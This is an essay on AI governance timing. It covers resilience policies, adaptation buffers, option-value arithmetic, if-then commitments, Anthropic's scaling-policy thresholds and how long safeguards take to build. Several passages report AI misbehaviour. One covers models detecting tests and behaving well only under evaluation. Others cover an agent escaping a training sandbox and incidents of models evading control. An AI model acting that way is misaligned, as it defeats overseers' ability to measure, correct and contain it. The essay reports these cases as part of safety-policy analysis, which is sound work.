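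In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from four ways to govern a new technology, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens described. Regulators can analyse risks in advance, take precautions, hold people liable for harm afterwards, or build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think analysis and precaution suit AI badly because it is hard to identify risks before people use a system. Liability works better, but it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development.

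"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments fund research on risks, hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report harmful incidents, and build early warning systems. It calls these "no regret" policies because they would help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. It also favours some policies that could backfire. It argues that releasing powerful models openly would spread power and help defenders, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It advises governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

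People who favor waiting mainly want to postpone restrictions. Early rules can lock in categories that turn out to be wrong. For example, a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although one insurer uses it to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms. These two uses differ much more in risk than insurance as a whole differs from many other industries. The old categories would also apply to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

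Kapoor and Narayanan give historical examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any description of bomb-making online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

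These cases show that fear of a new technology can produce bad rules. They are weaker evidence that bad rules last, because Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it and the encryption rules were eventually reversed. The authors also chose cases in which restriction looks foolish in hindsight. They acknowledge that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, while the methods for building AI are widely known.

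Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of learning from experience is the spread of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and repaired them faster, and governments didn't restrict access to the internet. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while. Teenagers brought down major websites, worms did billions of dollars of damage, and earlier government action might plausibly have reduced it. It was possible to learn from the damage because companies could restore their systems afterwards, but people would not recover from a deadly engineered virus in the same way.

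The policy also has a practical weakness, which its proponents concede. Resilience needs many agencies, companies and local services to act together, and the US government has done little of what the policy's proponents recommend. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a more specific time to start. When a developer first trains a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, for example, few people can build or run such a model, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced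 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows and also blocks useful applications.

During a buffer, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, use the newest models in defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert advice. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous abilities, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising those abilities sooner, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps beginners with biological tasks.

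Suppose power companies need 18 months to fix their systems. If copies of the first capable model become widespread after 24 months, the companies finish with six months to spare. If that takes only six months, they finish a year late, unless someone recognised the danger a year before the first model existed.

Toner wrote that a model that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop only a couple of years later. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute essay put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. These gaps are different, since many people can use a model through the internet long before they can run it at home. The shorter one may matter more, because an attacker may need only internet access.

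The length of a buffer depends on how soon others can copy an existing ability, so slower progress at the leading companies would not necessarily lengthen it. Others can catch up more easily when the leaders slow down. Fast progress causes a separate problem, because several new threats may arrive together. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if society faces those threats, economic upheaval and the possible loss of control over superintelligent AI all within a few years.

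Toner's argument is also limited to misuse. If the danger is that the most advanced model acts against its developer, nobody has to copy it first, so there may be no buffer. Toner says that society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Even for misuse, she wants ambitious projects to begin urgently once a specific ability is in sight, so she opposes waiting for an actual attack.

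### The value of keeping options open

Economists use the term "option value" for the amount a person expects to save by deciding later, with better information, instead of committing now.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI poses no serious danger, a 25% chance that it poses danger A, and a 25% chance that it poses danger B. Each danger would cause $100 million of harm. A safeguard costs $20 million and stops only the danger it was designed for. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

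| Choice | No danger | Danger A | Danger B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Build only safeguard A now | 20 | 20 | 120 | 45 |
| Build both now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, then build the one needed | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Waiting saves $30 million compared with the best immediate choice, which is building both. But the last row assumes that the evidence always comes in time. If there is a chance *q* that a danger strikes before the right safeguard is ready, the average cost of waiting becomes

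0.5 × [(1 − q) × 20 + q × 100] = 10 + 40q

Waiting is still cheaper than building both if *q* is below 75%. If the harm is $1 billion instead, waiting costs 10 + 490*q* on average and is cheaper only if *q* is below about 6%. The case for waiting is therefore strong when the harm is moderate and repairable, but much weaker when a single failure would be disastrous. Slow progress may strengthen the case by lowering *q*.

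Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using such a calculation to choose a policy. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model, and that people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more. The objection applies to both sides, since someone who can't estimate *q* can't show that the expected harm from waiting is small. It favours measures that would be worthwhile under almost any estimate, which is the reason they give for their "no regret" policies.

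### False alarms

Another reason for waiting is that a warning that proves wrong makes people less likely to believe the next one. Suppose officials think a group that issues warnings is equally likely to be reliable, in which case 80% of its warnings are correct, or alarmist, in which case 10% are. They should give its first warning a 45% chance of being correct. If it turns out to be false, the chance that the group is reliable falls to

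(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

and its next warning deserves only a 23% chance. A single mistake has halved its credibility, even though the next danger may be real. The public response to *AI 2027* suggests that this is a realistic worry, as Gary Marcus was telling readers to relax a year before the scenario's authors moved their dates earlier again.

The risk of false alarms is a good reason to avoid confident warnings with exact dates, but a weaker reason to avoid safeguards, because a government can require companies to report incidents without telling anyone that disaster is near. A person who gives an event a 20% chance hasn't raised a false alarm if it doesn't happen, although the public may well see it that way. False alarms do the most damage to people who plan to wait for evidence, because they have no safeguards in place and depend on officials believing the warning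 when it comes.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to introduce safeguards. AI abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to gather and assess evidence about their effects. According to the report, governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm proof may expose people to serious harm. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, which is the second edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

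A United Nations scientific panel put more weight on the danger of delay. In July 2026 it warned that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel and the safety report are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel.

The safety report's figures show how quickly evidence goes out of date. The report used research published before December 2025 and said that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of a new Anthropic model at just over three hours. If "reliably" means roughly 80% of the time, the figure had grown sixfold within three months of the report's publication.

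The report also helps test whether mild dangers come before severe ones. In February it said current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. The incidents Bengio described to the Security Council in September did not amount to a permanent escape, so in this case milder forms did come first, and people had a chance to learn from them. But within seven months, alarming signs had appeared where there had been none.

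Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, its results would stay reassuring for as long as people relied on those tests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that AI's gradual effects so far don't make it continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples from electricity and the internet can't settle the matter, because neither technology could detect a test and change its behavior.

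### Promises with a trigger

A more careful way to wait is to promise a safeguard now and put it in place when a measurement shows it is needed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, promoted this approach under the name "if-then commitments". A company might promise, for example, that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with strong protections against misuse and theft.

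People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous ability can still agree to add safeguards once tests show it. Someone who expects the ability in 2050 can accept this promise because it will require little for decades, and someone who expects it next year can accept because the promise will soon take effect. Agreeing on the measurement in advance also makes the evidence harder to explain away later. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models, without waiting for an attack, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

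Governments can use triggers too. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials reconsider their plans when AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would base security measures on measured abilities, and help for workers on changes in the job market. The software trigger may be close. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, and at one doubling every four months, the best models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in January 2027. But succeeding half the time on tidy test tasks is a much lower bar than working dependably on real projects, so officials would have to decide which standard the trigger requires.

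A company can also withdraw its promise before it reaches the trigger. Anthropic's original policy required matching safeguards whenever a model passed certain thresholds, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic released a third version in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training if it couldn't be sure a model would be safe. One executive said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

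Karnofsky supported the change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the revision, notes that Anthropic had always been free to change its policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. That is a fair description of the terms, but it means the old pledge protected outsiders less than it seemed to. The promise matters most when models become powerful enough to reach a threshold, and competition is likely to be fiercest at that point.

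### Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold

Anthropic still has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra summarises its two conditions in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects that AI abilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
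- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early warning threshold. But METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

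Whether the conditions are met depends on how one reads them. METR's main estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, just under two, with a wide margin of error. The first condition also counts expected progress, so a company that measured 1.9 and expected further acceleration would meet it. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study that AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if it has to double the pace by itself.

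Readers had already found the definition unclear. Anthropic reworded it in April, five weeks after releasing the new policy. In May, METR criticised the company's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

A threshold also helps outsiders only if they learn when a company reaches it. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below two. Brinsa reports that the company allowed only in the private version that it might be higher. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed, and at the recent pace time horizons double in about that time.

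### Whether the safeguard will be ready

A trigger for building a safeguard helps only if people can put the safeguard in place before the danger arrives. A company that starts work at the threshold might finish with months to spare at the old pace of AI progress, but too late if the pace has doubled. This risk is especially high when the threshold is based on research acceleration, because a company reaches it just as progress is speeding up.

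One remedy is to set the trigger earlier, though this causes more false alarms. Another is to design and test the safeguard in advance and switch it on only at the threshold. In the earlier example, with $100 million of harm and a 30% chance of being late, waiting costs $22 million on average. If $5 million of preparation cuts that chance to 5%, the average cost falls to $17 million, including the preparation. With $1 billion of harm, the average cost falls from $157 million to $39.5 million. This preparation has to begin before anyone has measured the dangerous ability, so even a policy of waiting for the trigger requires some early work on safeguards.

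## The case for building safeguards early at any pace

Some people who expect powerful AI to take a long time still want work on safeguards to begin now. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away but could also come much sooner, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with him. He wants a mix of work that would help whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. If a safeguard takes years to build and nobody knows when AGI will arrive, there is reason to start early even if AGI is probably far off.

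### A five-year safeguard

Suppose a safeguard takes 5 years to build, and a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving in 3 years, a 30% chance of arriving in 6 and a 50% chance of arriving in 15. If work starts now, the safeguard is ready in year 5 and has a 20% chance of being too late, because only an arrival in year 3 would come before it. If work starts in 2 years, the safeguard is ready in year 7 and the chance of being too late rises to 50%, because an arrival in year 6 would also come before it.

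If AI progresses a quarter more slowly than forecast, the possible dates become 4, 8 and 20 years. The chance of being late is then 20% whether work starts today or in two years, so people who say that slow progress gives society more time can be right. But if they waited four years, the safeguard would be ready in year 9 and the chance of being late would be 50% again. In the earliest case, the safeguard is still a year late even if work starts today.

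| Pace compared with the forecast | Possible arrival, in years | Chance of being late if work starts now | If work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.4, 4.8 or 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3, 6 or 15 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4, 8 or 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6, 12 or 30 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 7.5, 15 or 37.5 | 0% | 0% |

At half the forecast pace, a safeguard started promptly would be ready before even the earliest arrival, and waiting would lose that advantage. Waiting makes no difference at three-quarters of the forecast pace. It also makes no difference at 1.25 times the forecast pace, but only because the safeguard would be too late for the middle date either way.

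A two-year delay matters only if the capability arrives between year 5 and year 7. Slower progress moves some possible dates out of that window and others into it. With only three possible dates, the chances change in jumps, but real forecasts spread over many years, so some probability nearly always falls inside the window. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current term and a 35% chance during the next. By those figures, a safeguard ready in January 2029 has a 28% chance of being late, and a four-year delay raises that chance to 63%.

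### Russell's asteroid

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same reasoning in 2019 to answer Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell wrote that when to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

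Russell gave another reason to start on the asteroid at once: "we can't say in advance how much time is needed". In the example above, suppose the safeguard is equally likely to take five years or seven. At the forecast pace, the chance of being late is 35% if work starts now and 50% if it starts in two years. At three-quarters of that pace, the chances are 20% and 35%. With this uncertainty, waiting two years adds 15 percentage points at either pace, so planners who don't know how long the work will take can't count on slower progress to make a delay harmless.

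The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review of the book Russell had adapted his article from. Hanson argued that astronomers would know what an asteroid was going to do, but nobody knew how future AI systems would be organised or which problems would be the most serious. He compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when it was far too early to do much that was useful. In such cases, he would gather general resources and wait to learn more. He also thought Russell was asking for a lot by wanting the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, when Russell himself expected superintelligence to take about eighty years.

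Hanson's objection is a good argument against designing a detailed fix for an unknown machine. It was stronger in 2020, before companies had built agents that researchers could study, and before any of those agents had escaped containment. It also assumes that, about ten years before the danger arrives, people will know much more than they do now. That would leave plenty of time to build a safeguard that takes five years, but only if people recognise that the ten years have begun.

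### Whether anyone will recognise the moment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in 2017 that they will not. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and take one another's calm as evidence of safety. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but in his view people leave when the alarm rings because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

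He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that everyone would accept. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. If the people closest to an invention can't see it coming, others probably can't either. And whenever AI does something impressive, people can say that the task was easier than they had thought. Someone who waits for a sign that everyone accepts will probably still be waiting when AGI arrives.

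One reader of the essay pointed out that this can happen without anyone being foolish. A person who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait would stay at 20 years for as long as it hadn't arrived. But there would always be a chance of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that it would arrive within the next five years, before a safeguard that takes five years to build was ready.

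Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that people often act on gradually mounting evidence of danger without any alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA also spread from a small group. Real fire alarms also work less well than Yudkowsky assumed. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace concluded that embarrassment makes people slower to act but doesn't stop them.

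Events since then fit parts of both arguments. AI researchers moved their forecasts much earlier after ChatGPT appeared, so many people did respond to the evidence. But when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Gary Marcus compared the result to a chess computer's victory, the kind of reply Yudkowsky had predicted. A gradual response is enough only if there is still time to finish the safeguard after most people are convinced. In the example, if most people aren't convinced until year 2, work starts two years late.

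Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance, when doing so doesn't make them look frightened, what will set the alarm off and what everyone must do when it rings. Companies' promises to add safeguards once a test shows a dangerous ability work the same way. They answer part of Yudkowsky's argument, but somebody has to design the test and agree on the response beforehand.

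### The cost of early work that goes to waste

People know least about a danger when it is furthest away, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. Ord called this "nearsightedness" in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

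Suppose the five-year safeguard costs $50 million a year. If work starts now, there is a 50% chance that the team designs it for the wrong kind of AI. In that case, the team discovers the mistake after two years and starts again, having wasted $100 million. It then finishes in year 7, no later than a team that waited two years and chose the right design. On average, starting early wastes $50 million.

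At the forecast pace, the early start has a 35% chance of being late, halfway between 20% and 50%, while waiting has a 50% chance. If being late costs $1 billion, the early start saves $150 million on average, three times what it wastes. At three-quarters of the forecast pace, it saves nothing and the $50 million is a pure loss. If planners don't know which of these two paces is right, they should start early when

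p × 0.15 × cost of being late > $50 million

where *p* is the chance that the forecast pace is right. If being late costs $1 billion, starting now is worthwhile when *p* is above one third. If it costs $10 billion, *p* needs to be only about 3%. But if it costs $300 million, waiting is better even when the forecast pace is certain. Someone who is fairly sure that AI is progressing slowly may therefore still want to start early on the worst dangers, and someone who expects fast progress may want to wait on milder ones.

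### Work that is worth more when it comes early

Ord described several kinds of work for which an early start is an advantage:

- **Course setting** means working out which direction to take. A group that is heading the wrong way gains more from turning sooner.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting skills or influence. A person who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than someone who takes it at 50.
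- **Growth** means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could very well lead to a hundred extra hours of work.

He added, less confidently, that some research has to happen in a fixed order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Examples from business suggested that this required starting at most a couple of years early.

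Ord concluded that people should concentrate on these general kinds of work first and leave most research on specific dangers for later. He relied on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent researchers gave 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. His advice depends on when AGI is expected, because an organisation that needs ten years to grow is of little use if AGI arrives in three.

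By 2026 Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, but his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He also thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. In *Broad Timelines* he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If work starts today on a safeguard that takes five years to build, there is the same one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before it is ready.

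### Preparing for an early arrival that few others prepare for

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt gave another reason to work on specific dangers early, which Ord added to his essay as a postscript. If AI arrives soon, only the people working now can help make it safe, so each of them makes more difference than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to help.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. It compares extra work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with extra work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

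value of early-arrival work / value of late-arrival work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

In each pair, the subscript 1 means early arrival and 2 means late. *p* is the probability of that arrival, *n* is the relevance of work done today, and *r* is the total work people will have done in time. Total work matters because Cotton-Barratt assumes that, for a problem of unknown difficulty, each doubling of effort raises the chance of success by about the same amount. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

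Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable, although they considered an early arrival much less likely. A second version counts only the way in which work today attracts more work later. In that version, work aimed at a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two.

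The researchers' estimates were rough, with answers for r₂/r₁ running from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the result could be anything from about a half to ten. Arrival by 2035 also looks more likely now than those researchers thought in 2015, which favours work on early arrival. But far more people now work on AI safety, so early arrival is less neglected. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging against an early date and are betting on one.

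The five-year safeguard won't be ready if the capability arrives in year 3, so Cotton-Barratt's argument is also a reason to build something quicker alongside it. An emergency plan that takes 18 months would be ready before year 3 even if work began a year from now. It might be cruder and rest on guesses about what the AI will be like, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may be justified when time is short. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that such work also builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

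People may still avoid preparing for early arrival for fear of looking silly. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will seem to have wasted the effort 99 times in 100. Cotton-Barratt thought this probably led people to do too little such work. But he also warned that a large, confident effort could make it harder to get attention for a later arrival once the early date had passed.

### The dilemma of control

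Even if people learn more by waiting, they may find it harder to act on what they learn. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this "dilemma of control" in 1980. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

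Half of the dilemma supports waiting, although people sometimes cite the whole dilemma as a reason for early rules. Collingridge's own answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, designing systems that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched. For instance, a country can change direction more easily if it relies on many small units of production rather than a few huge ones.

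Past technologies show that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, notes that governments allowed millions of dirty cars onto the road before starting to clean them up. Late control worked, but it can work only where the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. Nuclear power and civil aviation needed a different approach, because a single failure can kill many people and the causes are hard to calculate in advance. Engineers built several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training. This was easier because technically competent organisations ran a relatively small number of facilities or standard designs.

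The article finds that people have had more trouble with risks that have newly discovered causes, depend on how people respond to a technology, or come from widespread, loosely defined abilities. General-purpose AI has all of these features, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so their training is easier to inspect.

Slower progress doesn't necessarily ease the dilemma. AI becomes harder to control as more people and businesses depend on it, and that dependence can grow even while AI's abilities improve slowly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that early action on limited information might prevent a harm that spreads through connected systems, while later action on better information might no longer work. The case for intervening against such harms can therefore weaken over time, even as evidence of the danger grows.

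### Which safeguards to start first

It makes most sense to start early on work that takes a long time and would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like.

| Type of safeguard | Example | Risk of wasted early work | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | An agency with technical staff and legal powers to inspect companies | Low to moderate, since staff can turn to new problems | Now |
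| Measurement | Teams that can design new tests and investigate incidents | Low for the teams, high for any single test | Now |
| Basic research | Methods for finding out what a model is trying to do | Moderate | Now, with several approaches |
| Emergency plans | Agreed steps for shutting down a dangerous system | Moderate | Now, because they cover the earliest dates |
| Fixes for particular models | A filter against one way of misusing one model | High once a new model replaces it | When the model exists |

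Most safeguards combine these types. Suppose three of the five years go into work that any design would need, such as passing a law and hiring inspectors, and the other two into rules for a particular kind of AI. If the general work starts now, the designers can wait until year 3 to choose the rules and still finish in year 5. At the forecast pace, the chance of being late stays at 20%, and the designers have three more years of evidence to help them choose the rules. If AI progresses a quarter more slowly, they can wait until year 5 and finish in year 7, a year before the middle arrival date. Evidence of slow progress is therefore more useful for timing the last, specific part of a safeguard than for deciding whether to begin.

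This answers much of Hanson's objection, since inspectors and researchers are general resources of the kind he would gather. Early work could still be wasted, because a law can give an agency the wrong powers and a fixed set of tests soon goes out of date, as METR's had by May 2026.

Fixes for particular models are also worth building when people already use those models, and they can help with later models too. Ord allowed that some specific research should come early because it shows whether a risk is credible and attracts more researchers to work on it.

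### What evidence on pace would change the conclusion

A later average date doesn't by itself justify waiting. If new evidence moved the last of the three possible dates from 15 years to 30, the average would rise from about 10 years to 17. But the chance that the safeguard is late would still be 20% if work starts now and 50% if it starts in two years, because a safeguard ready in year 7 was already in time for year 15.

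Waiting two years to start building a five-year safeguard would be justified if evidence showed that the danger was very unlikely to arrive between year 5 and year 7. For dangers that depend on AI taking over AI research, it would help to learn that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was a single jump and that new models still can't invent training methods as good as people's. Planners would also need to know that the safeguard will take five years, since an uncertain build time widens the range of arrival dates they have to rule out.

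Planners who become convinced that AI is speeding up should look for quicker safeguards as well as start earlier. At 1.25 times the forecast pace, the five-year safeguard has a 50% chance of being late even if work starts today. Shortening the work by six months would bring that chance back to 20%, because the safeguard would then be ready just before the middle date of 4.8 years.

Current models already pose some dangers that need safeguards however fast AI improves. Epoch AI judged that a model released in 2025 could give meaningful help to a beginner trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. A government that starts a five-year programme against that danger now will finish years after the capability arrived, even if AI never improves again.

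## How long safeguards take and whether development can be slowed

Five years is a realistic lead time for a large law, but actual times vary widely. Companies have put some safeguards in place within weeks, while parts of the European Union's AI Act will take more than seven years. If people can't finish a safeguard sooner, they may still be able to delay the capability it guards against.

### Laws

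The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and didn't fit the scheme well, because a general-purpose model has no single use. Legislators added rules for such models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, partly because standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

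| Safeguard | Proposed | In effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on a few uses, such as social scoring | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU duties for most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | April 2021 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
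| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | September 2026 | By November 2026 | Under 3 months |

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It was quick partly because it requires much less than the EU's law, and partly because legislators reused some of the work on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The lead time was almost two years if counted from the introduction of the vetoed bill.

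Anthropic decided on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the commitment, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the evaluators had started. A company can adopt a safeguard this fast because few people have to agree, but it can abandon one just as fast, as Anthropic did with its pledge to stop training.

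### Research with a deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it act as people intend. It promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at a very large scale. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power.

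The team existed for less than a year, so nobody can tell from this whether four years was realistic. The deadline is now seven months away, and the problem is still unsolved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.

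In April 2025 Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should reliably detect most of a model's problems. The company's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team will now favour safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

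Forecasts of safety research can therefore be too optimistic as well, and a safeguard that arrives a year late reduces the time to respond by as much as a capability that arrives a year early. Even the team's shorter programme runs to June 2028, later than many of the dates forecasters now give for AI taking over AI research.

### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI has made some safety work much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Such proofs have historically taken experts years; the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

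The comparison makes the gain look larger than it is. The seL4 researchers proved that their code does everything its specification requires, whereas the new proofs cover only chosen properties. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, for inputs up to a set size. Users also have to install the repaired version of a library before it protects them. But covering 123 libraries at once is still a large gain.

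METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on capabilities has roughly doubled, but the estimate doesn't cover safety work. Some safety work has probably sped up as much, because writing a monitor or running an experiment on a model is ordinary programming. Other parts are harder to automate, because models are still poor at designing tests and no program can confirm that a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. Researchers who aren't sure whether a model is trustworthy also have to check its safety research more carefully than its other work.

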